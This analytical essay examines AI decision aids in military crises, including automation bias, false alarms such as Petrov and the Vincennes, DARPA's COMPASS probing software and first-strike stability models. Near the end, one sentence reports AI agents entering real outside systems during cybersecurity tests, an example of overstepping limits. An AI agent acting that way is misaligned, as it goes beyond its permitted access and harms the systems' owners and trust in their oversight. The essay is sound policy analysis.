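All of these people knew they were in an exercise, and none had a commander setting rules for how far to trust the machine. In real operations, those rules can matter more than anyone's psychology. A disputed example is Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza to identify suspected Hamas members. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites reporting by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that staff often served as a "rubber stamp" for the system, although it was wrong in as many as 10% of cases. Kahn and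 colleagues think that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and that the way Lavender was used reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, an operator could have followed the rules carefully and still approved many mistakes.

### RYAN and Able Archer 83

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence began a worldwide search for signs of these preparations, under a programme called RYAN after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Officers abroad received lists of things to watch, such as how many lights were on at night in defence ministries and whether hospitals were buying more blood.

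RYAN had an early decision aid. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described a KGB computer model that compared Soviet and American power using about 40,000 weighted pieces of military, economic and political data. The model fixed American power at 100. Soviet specialists considered a Soviet score of 60 safe and 40 dangerous, and by 1984 the score had dropped to about 45. The score measured relative strength, but the KGB treated it as a warning because it assumed that the United States would attack once it was far enough ahead. That assumption about American intentions was built into the model before anyone entered any data.

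Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said that his colleagues collecting the indicators there did not expect an attack but reported the signs because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow received the reports without these doubts and asked for more, and the officers again supplied what they could find.

In early November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. According to Gordievsky, Moscow sent its stations an urgent telegram on the night of 8 November that wrongly reported an alert at American bases. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert, and some prepared aircraft to carry nuclear weapons. Leonard Perroots, the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe, saw signs of the Soviet alert and advised against raising the Western alert in response.

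The 1990 review concluded that the United States might unknowingly have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". It criticised American intelligence for dismissing Soviet fears, and judged that the officers who held back had acted on instinct, without knowing how frightened Soviet leaders might be. The government kept the review secret until 2015.

The historian Simon Miles disputes much of this in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). He used records from the former Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, and found no sign that its leaders mistook the Able Archer exercise for preparations to attack. Their intelligence services knew the exercise from previous years. Miles also argues that RYAN was still more of a plan than a working system in 1983.

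The board's account draws on secret American intelligence about the alerts, while Miles's draws on eastern documents that the board could not see. The alerts show that some Soviet commanders took precautions, but commanders may do that during a rival's exercise without believing that war is hours away. Much of the Western picture of RYAN came from Gordievsky, so later accounts that repeat it do not confirm it independently. The danger was probably smaller than popular accounts suggest, though the loaded aircraft make it hard to dismiss entirely.

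If Miles is right, the error never reached the people who could have acted on it. One possible reason is that the Warsaw Pact had evidence from outside RYAN's lists. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, later said he had reported that NATO was not preparing to attack, though he had an interest in presenting himself as a peacemaker. Still, an agent who reads an opponent's plans is a better source on its intentions than the lights in its offices.

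### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty in the control bunker south of Moscow, saw that the computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and relations with Washington were very poor.

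Petrov decided that the warning was false. Keating, like many others, writes that he chose not to alert his superiors, but Petrov said he telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction. Reporting a malfunction is a stronger act than staying silent, because he would have been telling the next person in the chain what to conclude. There were no missiles, and investigators later concluded that the satellite had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds, which was misidentified as the flames of rocket engines.

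Petrov had specific reasons to doubt the warning. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, because launching only five would leave the United States open to retaliation. If a real attack would look like this one time in a hundred, and a fault would look like this half the time, then a fault is 50 times as likely as a real attack to produce such a warning. He also knew that the system was new and had doubts about it, and the operators who watched the satellite's optical images had seen no missiles. Ground radar could not yet detect missiles, but it would detect any real ones within minutes.

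Petrov was still guessing, and he later put the chances that the warning was real at about even. He thought colleagues with a purely military education might have reported the warning as an attack. His superiors eventually reprimanded him for not keeping his log up to date during the alarm.

It is less clear that Petrov saved the world. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that neither the Soviet Union nor Russia would have decided to use nuclear weapons on the evidence of a single system. A government would say that whether or not it was true, but there were radar and senior officers between Petrov's bunker and a launch. He certainly kept frightened leaders from being told that a false warning was real.

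### USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that both airliners and Iranian fighters used. About seven minutes later the ship shot down the aircraft, Iran Air Flight 655, with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The crew thought it was an F-14 fighter diving towards them.

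The cruiser's Aegis system, which tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles to them, had recorded an aircraft that was climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code. Kahn and colleagues use the case as an example of algorithm aversion, and write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner but the crew rejected this. The US Navy's investigation supports the weaker claim that Aegis had the right altitude and code. The system did not label the aircraft as an airliner. The sailors had to work that out, and the large displays did not show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. To find out, someone had to read the altitude off a small screen, wait and read it again.

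The crew made a series of small mistakes. One operator reported a code associated with Iranian military aircraft. He had probably left his equipment set to read signals from the airport, where it picked up an aircraft on the ground. A sailor looked through a list of commercial flights and missed this one, which had left late. Crew members called out that the aircraft was descending, and others repeated it. One officer did say it might be a commercial flight, and the captain acknowledged the remark. The ship also broadcast warnings, but mostly on a military frequency that the airliner's pilots could not hear.

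Navy psychologists called this "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit what they see and hear to a story they already expect. The crew of *Vincennes* acted on a false alarm, but they had reason to expect an attack. They were in a gun battle, and intelligence had warned of Iranian fighters at Bandar Abbas. The year before, an Iraqi aircraft had fired missiles into the American frigate *Stark*, killing 37 sailors, after the ship's crew missed the threat and failed to defend against it.

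The frigate *Sides* was tracking the same aircraft, and its captain, David Carlson, judged it harmless. Carlson later wrote that he was astonished when the *Vincennes* crew announced that they would fire, but that he did not press for the identification to be rechecked. *Vincennes* had the most advanced air-defence system in the fleet, which may have made it hard for the captain of a smaller ship to believe that the *Vincennes* crew was wrong.

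### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the American military stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. On 18 September, CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which reported, citing four anonymous sources, that the intelligence was false.

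*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the fullest summary of what those sources said. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report and found the mistake.

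The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that commanders treated the report as accurate and that the ship continued its voyage. CNN's sources also described similar earlier errors and said the U.S. military services had no common procedure for catching them.

Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, who accepted an extraordinary claim about a cargo that very few ships carry. It fits the commanders less well. They had a report in the usual format from a colleague in the usual job, and apparently did not know that a chatbot had written any of it. People can't trust a machine too much if they don't know one is involved. The West Point cadets deferred less often to an adviser that was still in testing, but they could do so only because somebody had told them about the testing.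 A note on the report saying where its conclusion came from might have prompted someone to ask about the cargo earlier.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now runs crisis simulations at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always left out where their data came from. Schneider thinks AI lets them be more confident while seeing less of the source. An older case, which involved no chatbot, supports her first point. In 1993 the United States accused the Chinese container ship *Yinhe* of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships followed it for weeks, until inspectors in a Saudi port opened its containers and found none. In 2026 the chatbot probably made it easier to produce a convincing false report.

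The *Yinhe* incident is also a reason to be careful with the most quoted line in the CNN story, a source's remark that the report "almost started a war". China was furious in 1993 but did not fight. A boarding by armed troops in the middle of a war would have been more dangerous than an inspection in port, especially if the Chinese crew had resisted. But four anonymous accounts can't establish how close the boarding came to happening, or what Beijing would have done. If it had gone ahead, Washington would have escalated deliberately on a false premise, as in the Gulf of Tonkin, and China would have seen troops seize an innocent ship.

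Much else is still unknown. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that its destination is also unclear. Feng's *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*, says CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The difference matters because a fault in a system that thousands of analysts use is a bigger problem than one analyst's poor choice of tool. It is also unclear how officials discovered the error. A routine check may have caught it, or somebody may have been suspicious.

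The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. US Central Command had no immediate comment for the news agency AFP. Feng quotes Chinese academics who want the two countries to cooperate on AI safety, but reports no statement from the Chinese government. When Keating wrote about the incident on 2 October, the story was still based on CNN's sources. Their account is plausible and detailed, but it has no official confirmation.

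### Where the doubt was lost

Petrov and the crew of *Vincennes* both overrode what their equipment showed, but Petrov correctly dismissed a false alarm, while the crew killed 290 people. A rule of always trusting the machine or always trusting the human would have failed in one of these cases. The more useful differences among the four cases are what happened to people's doubts and whether anyone with separate evidence could speak up in time.

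| Case | Time available | What happened to the doubt | Separate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RYAN, from 1981 | Years | Officers abroad left it out of their reports | Spies with access to NATO's plans |
| Petrov, 1983 | Minutes | Petrov passed it on by calling the warning a malfunction | Optical images at once, radar soon after |
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | About seven minutes | Repeated shouts of "descending" drowned it out | Another ship's radar, whose captain did not press the point |
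| Chinese ship, 2026 | Unknown, but enough to launch aircraft | A standard report format hid it | The original intelligence, which officials reread just before the boarding |

Having more time mattered less than one might expect, because it helps only if people use it to look at new evidence. Petrov made the right call within minutes, while the KGB spent years collecting the same weak signs.

Doubt also tended to disappear as information passed from one person to another, so the person deciding had less reason to hesitate than the person who had supplied the information. A KGB officer in London knew that a lit window meant little, but the reader in Moscow learned only that it was lit. The sailor who first called out "descending" may have been unsure, but by the third repetition it sounded like a fact. The American commanders didn't know, as their analyst did, that a chatbot had identified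 the cargo.

Adding more reviewers does not help much if they all read the same summary. Suppose a wrong report from Osk's aid has to pass three officers, each with the cadets' 8.3% chance of being misled. If all three check the radar tracks separately, the error gets through about once in 1,700 times. If the first officer checks the tracks and the other two read only that officer's conclusion, it gets through about once in twelve. The report carries three signatures in both cases, so a minister could not tell from the page how it was checked.

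The real figures would be worse than the first because three officers from the same navy share training and expectations, so their mistakes are not independent, as *Vincennes* showed. They would perhaps be better than the second because an experienced reader can sometimes spot a bad conclusion, even without seeing the data, when it is very unlikely. Petrov did this when he asked why anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles.

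To catch an aid's mistake, someone also needs a reason to check its output. Officials reread the report on the Chinese ship because they were about to send armed troops aboard, an operation that leads many people to ask questions. When an aid misses a threat, people have no such reason to check. Kahn and colleagues could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, since participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice. These errors are the more likely kind at the reef. If Osk's aid wrongly lists Verrin's new buoy as an old fishing marker, Osk won't launch an aircraft, and nobody will have a reason to open the file.

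## Does automated probing risk escalation that nobody intended?

Automated probing risks unintended escalation, because software that searches for the most revealing action will sometimes select one that frightens the opponent. So far Osk's aid has only interpreted what Verrin happened to do. It could also recommend a probe, such as flying a drone low over the anchored fishing boats to see whether Verrin's navy comes to protect them. If warships arrive, Osk will have learned something about the boats. But Verrin may conclude that Osk was using the drone to pick targets.

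### What COMPASS was for

DARPA set up COMPASS (Collection and Monitoring via Planning for Active Situational Scenarios) to build software that recommends probes. DARPA's *Making Gray-Zone Activity more Black and White* (2018) announced the programme. Commanders usually observe before they act, but DARPA argued that this fails in the grey zone, where the signals are often too thin to support a conclusion and the opponent may have planted some of them. COMPASS would use game theory to find the stimuli that would reveal most about an opponent's intentions. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2019), a budget document, calls this "active sensing". It lists $10.5 million for the programme in the 2019 financial year and a request for $19.2 million for 2020.

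Heather Roff (2018), who works on the ethics of military AI, describes three technical areas. One team would write software to discover an opponent's goals and strategy. Another would estimate how the opponent was carrying out the campaign, including who was involved and the order of events. The third would combine both on one screen, which would recommend probes and track the opponent's progress.

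The screen showed a diagram of the opponent's possible goals, the steps towards each and the signs of each step, with probabilities attached. Analysts could change the probabilities or add their own explanations. The software would then select probes for "minimum cost and maximum information gain", according to *Human / Machine partnership in complex situations* by the programme's manager, Fotis Barlos (2019).

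### How much a probe can teach

Information gain is the amount by which a probe is expected to reduce uncertainty. If *p* is the probability that Verrin is hostile, Osk's uncertainty in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Uncertainty is 1 bit at even odds and 0 bits at certainty. Suppose Osk starts at even odds that Verrin is hostile and sends the drone past at a distance. A hostile Verrin would react 80% of the time and a harmless one 20%. If Verrin reacts, the probability that it is hostile rises to 80%, and if not, it falls to 20%. Either way, about 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain, so the probe removes about 0.28 bits.

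Osk could instead send the drone straight at the boats with its targeting radar on. A hostile Verrin would then react 90% of the time, but a harmless one would react 70% of the time, because anyone might react to that approach.

| Probe | Hostile Verrin reacts | Harmless Verrin reacts | Chance of hostility after a reaction | Chance of hostility after none | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
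| Drone at a distance | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% | 0.28 bits |
| Drone with targeting radar | 90% | 70% | 56% | 25% | 0.05 bits |

The alarming probe gets more reactions, but Osk learns about a sixth as much from it, and it frightens a harmless Verrin three and a half times as often. This supports the idea behind COMPASS, since software that really maximised information gain would reject the targeting radar even if nobody told it to be careful.

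But bits don't measure whether Osk can use what it learns. If only one mile of water is at stake, Osk should fire on the boats only when it is more than 90% sure that they belong to a campaign. Probing with the distant drone can't make Osk more than 80% sure, so Osk would hold its fire whatever it learned.

With the whole reef at stake, Osk loses 12 if it lets a campaign pass and 9 if it uses force against an innocent approach. At even odds its better choice is to resist, with an expected loss of 4.5. Probing with the distant drone would cut this to 2.1, and probing with the alarming one would cut it to 3.75. Suppose also that each time Osk frightens a harmless Verrin, it loses another 3, because Verrin sends warships that it would otherwise have kept at home. The distant drone is still worthwhile, with a total expected loss of 2.4. The alarming one brings the total to 4.8, so Osk would do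 better to resist without probing. Software may still recommend the alarming drone if its "minimum cost" includes only Osk's fuel and not the opponent's fear.

All of this depends on estimates of the four reaction rates. Roff's main objection to COMPASS is that the programme assumed everyone involved was rational. Its call for proposals excluded theories about "human judgment, irrationality, biases" and the limits of what people can take in. A rational and harmless Verrin might ignore a drone at night, but a tired radar operator with a nervous commander might react to it. A model without such people will tend to underestimate how often a harmless Verrin reacts, and so make provocative probes look more informative than they are.

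Roff also doubted that software could search so many possible actions and outcomes quickly enough to be useful without simplifying the world so much that its advice was worthless. Operators would be expected to resolve whatever the software left ambiguous, but they would struggle if they couldn't see how it had reached its estimates.

An opponent who knows about the method can defeat it more simply. If a hostile Verrin orders its captains to react only as often as harmless ones would, the information gain falls to zero.

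### The test in COMPASSville

Sandia National Laboratories, an American government research centre, tested the COMPASS software in a simulated city. *The Grey Zone Test Range Integrated Urban Simulation Environment* (Kelic, Beyeler and colleagues, 2020) describes the city, COMPASSville, which was set on the site of Hargeisa in Somaliland and had 480,000 simulated inhabitants. The simulation modelled their electricity, food, fuel, traffic and mood. In one year-long script, China wanted land for a naval base and tried to make Somaliland dependent on its support, while Somalia, Russia and the armed group al-Shabaab pursued their own aims. The software received news banners, security bulletins, polls and social media trends. Some of these held real clues, some were deliberately misleading, and others reported events such as concerts and sandstorms.

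The four competing teams could probe by watching a fuel depot, surveying a neighbourhood, sending patrols or setting up a decoy computer. They could also break equipment, remove food from the market, run a media campaign or launch a cyberattack, though Sandia included these actions mainly for the hostile side. Probes and attacks came from the same list in the simulator, and a real target would often have trouble telling them apart.

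By the end of the simulated year, three of the four teams met the criteria for accuracy, for precision (the share of their claims that were right) and, on at least one kind of hypothesis, for recall (the share of the truth they found). The fourth team made good estimates early on but missed some criteria at the end. By then, the programme had dropped some of its original numerical goals.

Kelic and colleagues found no tendency for the probes to improve the estimates, and the software did not detect that the probes were yielding no information. They attribute this to the short time the teams had to learn how probes worked in the simulator, and say the result isn't evidence against probing in general. Another likely reason is that the hostile actors followed a script. A probe could uncover or block their planned actions but couldn't make them change their plans, and probing is supposed to yield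 information through a live opponent's reaction.

Because of the script, the test also revealed nothing about escalation. The teams were meant to find probes that would clarify an opponent's goals "without provoking unwanted reactions", but China in COMPASSville could not misread a patrol and send troops. The measures that Kelic and colleagues list cover how good the estimates were and how quickly they improved, but not whether a probe frightened an opponent.

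Even passive watching barely improved the estimates over the year, though recall rose somewhat. All the teams had received the same background on each actor's habits, and Kelic and colleagues suspect that the software may have given it too much weight. If so, the three teams passed largely because they started from good assumptions. Their task was also easier because a goal had to be something visible inside the simulation, such as a friendly local government. The software therefore could not wrongly infer a plan for world domination, a kind of mistake that real analysts can make.

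According to DARPA (2020), intelligence and operations staff at Indo-Pacific Command in Hawaii spent three days in December 2019 testing three versions of the software, from Raytheon BBN, Systems & Technology Research and Lockheed Martin. They had to work out what four actors were doing from the equivalent of ten days of events. A colonel there said that COMPASS had "potential to be an extremely useful tool", but DARPA published no scores. The simulator ran without its infrastructure and population models, so the trial mainly tested reading events rather than probing. DARPA planned further tests on real data. It now lists the programme as complete but does not name any headquarters that adopted the software.

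The public record therefore contains no good test of software that probes a reacting opponent. People have probed each other for much longer, and that history shows what such software would have to predict.

### The DESOTO patrols

Starting in 1962, American destroyers on DESOTO patrols sailed along the coasts of China, Korea and North Vietnam to intercept radar and radio signals from international waters. *The Gulf of Tonkin Incident*, a declassified article from the internal journal of the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, says the patrols were meant to establish an American presence, collect intelligence and act as "a minor Cold War irritant" to China.

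The first patrol was an intelligence success because China reacted to it. Chinese ships shadowed the destroyer *De Haven*, jammed its communications and displayed false hull numbers. Eight more patrols that year produced almost nothing new. China did send "serious warnings", but by 1963 it had issued more than 350 of them over American ships and aircraft. When an opponent protests at everything, its protests have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and so provide little information. Anyone judging patrols by their results then has a reason to try somewhere more sensitive. The NSA article doesn't say that the Navy reasoned this way, but the patrols did move on to the Gulf of Tonkin. In early 1964 North Vietnamese radar stations tracked the destroyer *Craig* closely, and the Americans learned where the stations were.

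The destroyer *Maddox* arrived at the end of July 1964 with orders to locate coastal radars, note navigation aids and watch the junk fleet for signs of smuggling to the south. On the night of 30 July, South Vietnamese commandos in a separate programme run by the Pentagon fired on two North Vietnamese islands. The crew of *Maddox* saw patrol boats chasing the raiders and later reported that they had known nothing of the raid. The VVA Veteran, a magazine for Vietnam veterans, adds that the ship's captain had asked before sailing whether Hanoi would react, and a signals intelligence officer had told him it was very unlikely. The NSA warned the Navy on 1 August that the patrols might be in danger, and North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the next day.

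The patrol's purpose was to gather intelligence, and Hanoi probably took it for part of the raids. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara told President Johnson the following morning that the timing had "undoubtedly led them to connect the two events". That inference would have been partly right. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008) says the two operations were not coordinated, but it also reports that planners had scheduled the 1964 patrols near the raids and that one of the patrols' main tasks was to collect information the raiders could use.

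Other official accounts are less definite. The NSA article says it is impossible to tell whether Hanoi connected the ship with the raid. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 2b*, from the Defense Department's secret history of the war, calls the attack "puzzling" and suggests it may have been meant to ward off the patrols.

Washington responded by sending *Maddox* back with a second destroyer and air cover to show resolve. That night the commandos raided the coast again. On 4 August, Johnson asked whether North Vietnam wanted a war. The CIA's director, John McCone, said no, and that it was reacting defensively to the attacks on its islands. That was a sensible explanation of the torpedo attack two days earlier, but they were discussing a second attack, which had never happened, and the air strikes went ahead.

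If its operators had no access to the secret raiding programme, a probing aid would have had the same blind spot as the captain of *Maddox*. It would have rated the patrol as low risk and the torpedo attack as strong evidence of hostility. Hanoi had reason to link the patrol to the raids, whatever the ship's captain knew, because it saw American-backed raiders and an American ship off the same island within days of each other.

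### Korean Air Lines Flight 007

A probe can also endanger people who have no part in it. In the early 1980s American bombers and naval aircraft repeatedly flew towards Soviet airspace and turned away at the last moment. *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997), by the CIA historian Benjamin Fischer, describes these flights as psychological operations that also exposed gaps in Soviet warning systems. In April 1983 aircraft from American carriers flew over Zeleny, a Soviet-held island north of Japan. Soviet fighters failed to stop them, and Moscow disciplined air-defence officers in the region.

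On 1 September a Korean airliner flying from Alaska to Seoul drifted some 500 kilometres off course, most likely because its crew had left the autopilot holding a fixed heading. An American RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft had been flying off Kamchatka that night. The airliner crossed Kamchatka and then Sakhalin, and a Soviet fighter shot it down. The fighter's pilot, Gennady Osipovich, later said he had seen rows of windows and known that it was a civilian type of plane, but thought one could easily be converted for military use.

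The airliner's crew intended only to reach Seoul. Soviet commanders inferred that it was on an intelligence mission, probably after confusing its radar track with the RC-135's. The earlier American flights made that mistake more likely by giving Soviet air defence recent experience of real intruders. They may also have made it riskier for an officer to hesitate, since commanders knew what had followed the failure in April. Nobody can show that the airliner would have survived without those flights, because Soviet fighters had already fired on an off-course Korean airliner in 1978. But scoring each flight by information gain would have counted only what it revealed about Soviet defences, not how it changed their likely response to the next stray aircraft.

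### The EP-3 collision

On 1 April 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft was collecting signals about 110 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan when a Chinese fighter came up beside it and the two collided. The fighter's pilot, Wang Wei, died, and the damaged EP-3 made an emergency landing on Hainan without permission. China held the American plane's 24 crew members for 11 days.

The Americans intended a routine flight, and the Chinese pilots wanted to drive the plane away. American officials had complained months earlier that Chinese interceptors were flying dangerously close. Beijing saw the presence of a foreign spy plane near its coast as the provocation, while Washington saw the interception as the provocation. After the collision, each government publicly blamed the other's pilot. China said the slow, propeller-driven EP-3 had suddenly veered into the fighter, which is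 hard to reconcile with the fighter's speed and agility.

The collision was an accident that resulted from two deliberate policies, and a model of intent would have revealed little about either. Washington already knew that China objected to the flights. It needed an estimate of how close a particular pilot would come, which depends more on skill and temper than on national strategy. The crisis ended when the United States said it was "very sorry" for Wang's death and for landing without permission. That wording let China release the crew without Washington accepting blame for the collision.

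### Drones over the Gulf and Poland

In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone that was monitoring a tense stretch of water. The United States said the drone was over international waters, while Iran said it had entered Iranian airspace. Iranian commanders presented the shootdown as a deliberate message that their borders were a red line. One commander said that a crewed American aircraft had been nearby and that Iran had chosen to spare it.

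President Trump drew a different inference, at least in public, suggesting that somebody "loose and stupid" had fired by mistake. He said it would have made a big difference if a person had been on board. After calling off the air strikes, he said that killing an estimated 150 people would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Treating the act as a possible mistake left more room for restraint than accepting Iran's own explanation would have.

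Russian drones entered Poland on the night of 9 September 2025, during a large attack on Ukraine. The Polish government counted about 20. Polish and Dutch fighters shot down a few of them, the first time NATO aircraft had fired on Russian drones over allied territory during the war. Many were cheap decoys without warheads. Russia said it had not planned to hit anything in Poland, and Belarus said jamming had sent some of the drones astray. Polish leaders called the incursion deliberate, citing the number of drones. Trump said it could have been a mistake.

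Jamming sends drones off course and could easily have explained one or two strays. About 20 in a night makes a deliberate probe more likely, though a large attack through heavy jamming could also produce many strays at once. Whatever it intended, Moscow saw how soon allied fighters took off, what they were prepared to shoot at and how far the allies disagreed about the cause. NATO also used advanced fighters against decoys that cost a tiny fraction as much. To deny an opponent this information, a defender would have to respond less, and would then risk suggesting to the opponent that the border is open.

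### Does losing a drone provoke less retaliation?

The best evidence that probing with machines may be safer comes from the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg. In the wargames reported in *Wargame of Drones* (2022), separate groups of national security professionals worked through the same crisis, except that the opponent shot down a crewed aircraft in some groups and a drone in others. The groups that lost a drone tended to retaliate with less force. Lin-Greenberg calls this remote-controlled restraint, and also found support for it in a survey experiment and historical cases.

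Events since 2001 fit this well. In March 2023 a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and the drone crashed. The incident resembled the EP-3 collision, except that no pilot died and no crew was detained. The United States published video of the encounter and continued its drone flights.

But drones also make governments more willing to take risks, and the extra flights can outweigh the milder responses. Suppose Osk makes ten crewed flights a year past Verrin's boats, with a 1% chance of losing an aircraft on each, and would retaliate after half of such losses. It should expect to retaliate once every 20 years. If it switches to drones, it might fly 100 times a year. Verrin might shoot more readily, so that Osk loses 3% of the drones, while Osk might retaliate after only one loss in ten. It would then retaliate about once every three years. Retaliation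 would be six times as frequent, even though each loss would be only one-fifth as likely to cause it. Software that recommends a new probe every morning would increase the number of flights further.

The wargames also show only how a government responds when it loses a drone, while the danger at the reef begins with how Verrin responds when it sees one. A drone with its targeting radar on may be just as frightening as a crewed aircraft. A government that expects a surprise attack might find it more frightening, since an attacker would send drones first. In 1964 Hanoi was the target of the patrols, so Lin-Greenberg's result would not have helped to predict what it did.

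### When both sides automate

Suppose Verrin buys a similar aid and neither country is planning an attack. Each starts with a 20% estimate that the other is hostile. Osk's software recommends a drone flight past the boats, and Verrin's recommends tracking the drone with a fire-control radar to see whether it leaves. Each program rates the other side's action as four times as likely from a hostile opponent as from a harmless one, the same ratio as for the distant drone. Each side's estimate rises to 50%.

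The first exchange also makes another probe look more useful. With these reaction rates, a probe yields about 0.18 bits of information when the estimate is 20%, and 0.28 bits, the maximum, when it is 50%. Both programs therefore recommend another probe, and both opponents react again. Each side's estimate that the other is an enemy rises to 80%, and after a third exchange to 94%, although both governments are harmless. That exceeds the 90% threshold at which Osk would fire on the boats even for a single mile of water.

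The programs went wrong by using the same reaction rates in every round. After the first drone, a harmless Verrin is nervous and much more likely to react to the second. If the true rates are now those of the alarming probe, 90% and 70%, the likelihood ratio falls from 4 to about 1.3. Osk's estimate should then rise from 50% to 56% in the second round and 62% in the third. That is still too high, because Verrin is harmless, but it is far below 94%.

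Barlos described COMPASS as a repeated game in which the software tries to predict how the opponent will respond to each action, so in principle it could have made this correction. DARPA's plans for 2020 also included improving the tools to account for adversaries that adapt. Sandia could not test whether the software could do this because the opponents in COMPASSville were scripted.

Even if Osk's software allows for the fact that Osk's drones have made Verrin nervous, Verrin's software may still count every flight as new evidence of an attack. Verrin sees Osk mapping the boats' positions, timing the patrols and testing the radars, which Osk would also do before an attack. It cannot see that the flights came from a program designed to reduce uncertainty. NATO's Able Archer 83 exercise had a similar problem because, as a rehearsal for war, it had to look like the real thing.

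Computer networks are an even harder case because a spy and a saboteur often need the same access, so an owner who finds an intruder may not know which it is. Intrusions may also happen without any government choosing them. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that AI agents had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that year. If an agent from one of Osk's tests strayed into Verrin's naval network, Osk might truthfully say that nobody had ordered it. Verrin would have little reason to believe this, because it has said the same about its drunken skipper.

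## Do faster decisions make a crisis less stable?

Faster decisions make a crisis less stable when they mainly help whoever strikes first, and more stable when they give the threatened side time to check what is happening. Crisis stability means that neither side sees an advantage in striking first. Osk and Verrin have little reason to strike while they are arguing about a buoy. But suppose the dispute gets worse until each country has warships within missile range of the other's main harbour. Either navy could then lose most of its ships in an hour if the other fired first.

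### The fear of being struck first

*The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) asks whether two rational players who both understand their predicament could still frighten each other into attacking. In Schelling's example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar thinks so.

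A simple model captures part of this. Let *F* be what a side loses if it strikes first, and *S* what it loses if the other side does. If neither side strikes, neither loses anything. If Osk thinks the chance that Verrin will attack is *p*, it expects to lose *p* × *S* by waiting and *F* by striking. Osk therefore strikes when *p* is above *F*/*S*.

The model leaves out a lot. Osk gets one decision with two choices, so it can't telephone Verrin or wait ten minutes for another radar reading. The loss from striking first is the same whether or not Verrin was about to attack, although a needless war would surely be worse. Peace carries no loss, even though keeping a navy on alert is expensive. The model also treats *p* as fixed, whereas Schelling worried that each side's fear increases the other's.

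Even so, it shows why the kind of speed matters. In the table, faster attack planning lets Osk destroy more of Verrin's ships before they can fire back, so Osk loses less if it strikes first. If Verrin strikes first, Osk loses less with better warning, because it can get its ships out of harbour in time.

| Case | *F* | *S* | Limit (*F*/*S*) | What Osk does at an estimate of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
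| No new software | 60 | 100 | 0.6 | Waits |
| Faster attack planning | 40 | 100 | 0.4 | Strikes |
| Better warning | 60 | 80 | 0.75 | Waits |

If Verrin is only holding an exercise, Osk's mistaken estimate of 0.5 starts a war only in the second case. A system that did both jobs, with *F* at 40 and *S* at 80, would give a limit of 0.5, still lower than the limit without software. To keep the limit at 0.6, the warning would have to cut *S* to about 67.

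Verrin's limit changes too, even if Verrin buys nothing. If Osk can attack more effectively, Verrin loses more by being struck first. If that raises Verrin's *S* from 100 to 120 while its *F* stays at 60, its limit falls from 0.6 to 0.5. Better warning for Osk raises Verrin's limit, because a surprise attack on Osk would achieve less.

Verrin may struggle to tell which kind of system Osk has bought. CSCAP, a network of security institutes around the Pacific, distinguishes two kinds of military data link in Northeast Asia. "Kill-chain" links help forces identify and strike targets, and "warning-chain" links carry early warning to defenders. Both kinds often run through satellites, so a new satellite link could look threatening to Verrin even if Osk wanted it only for warning.

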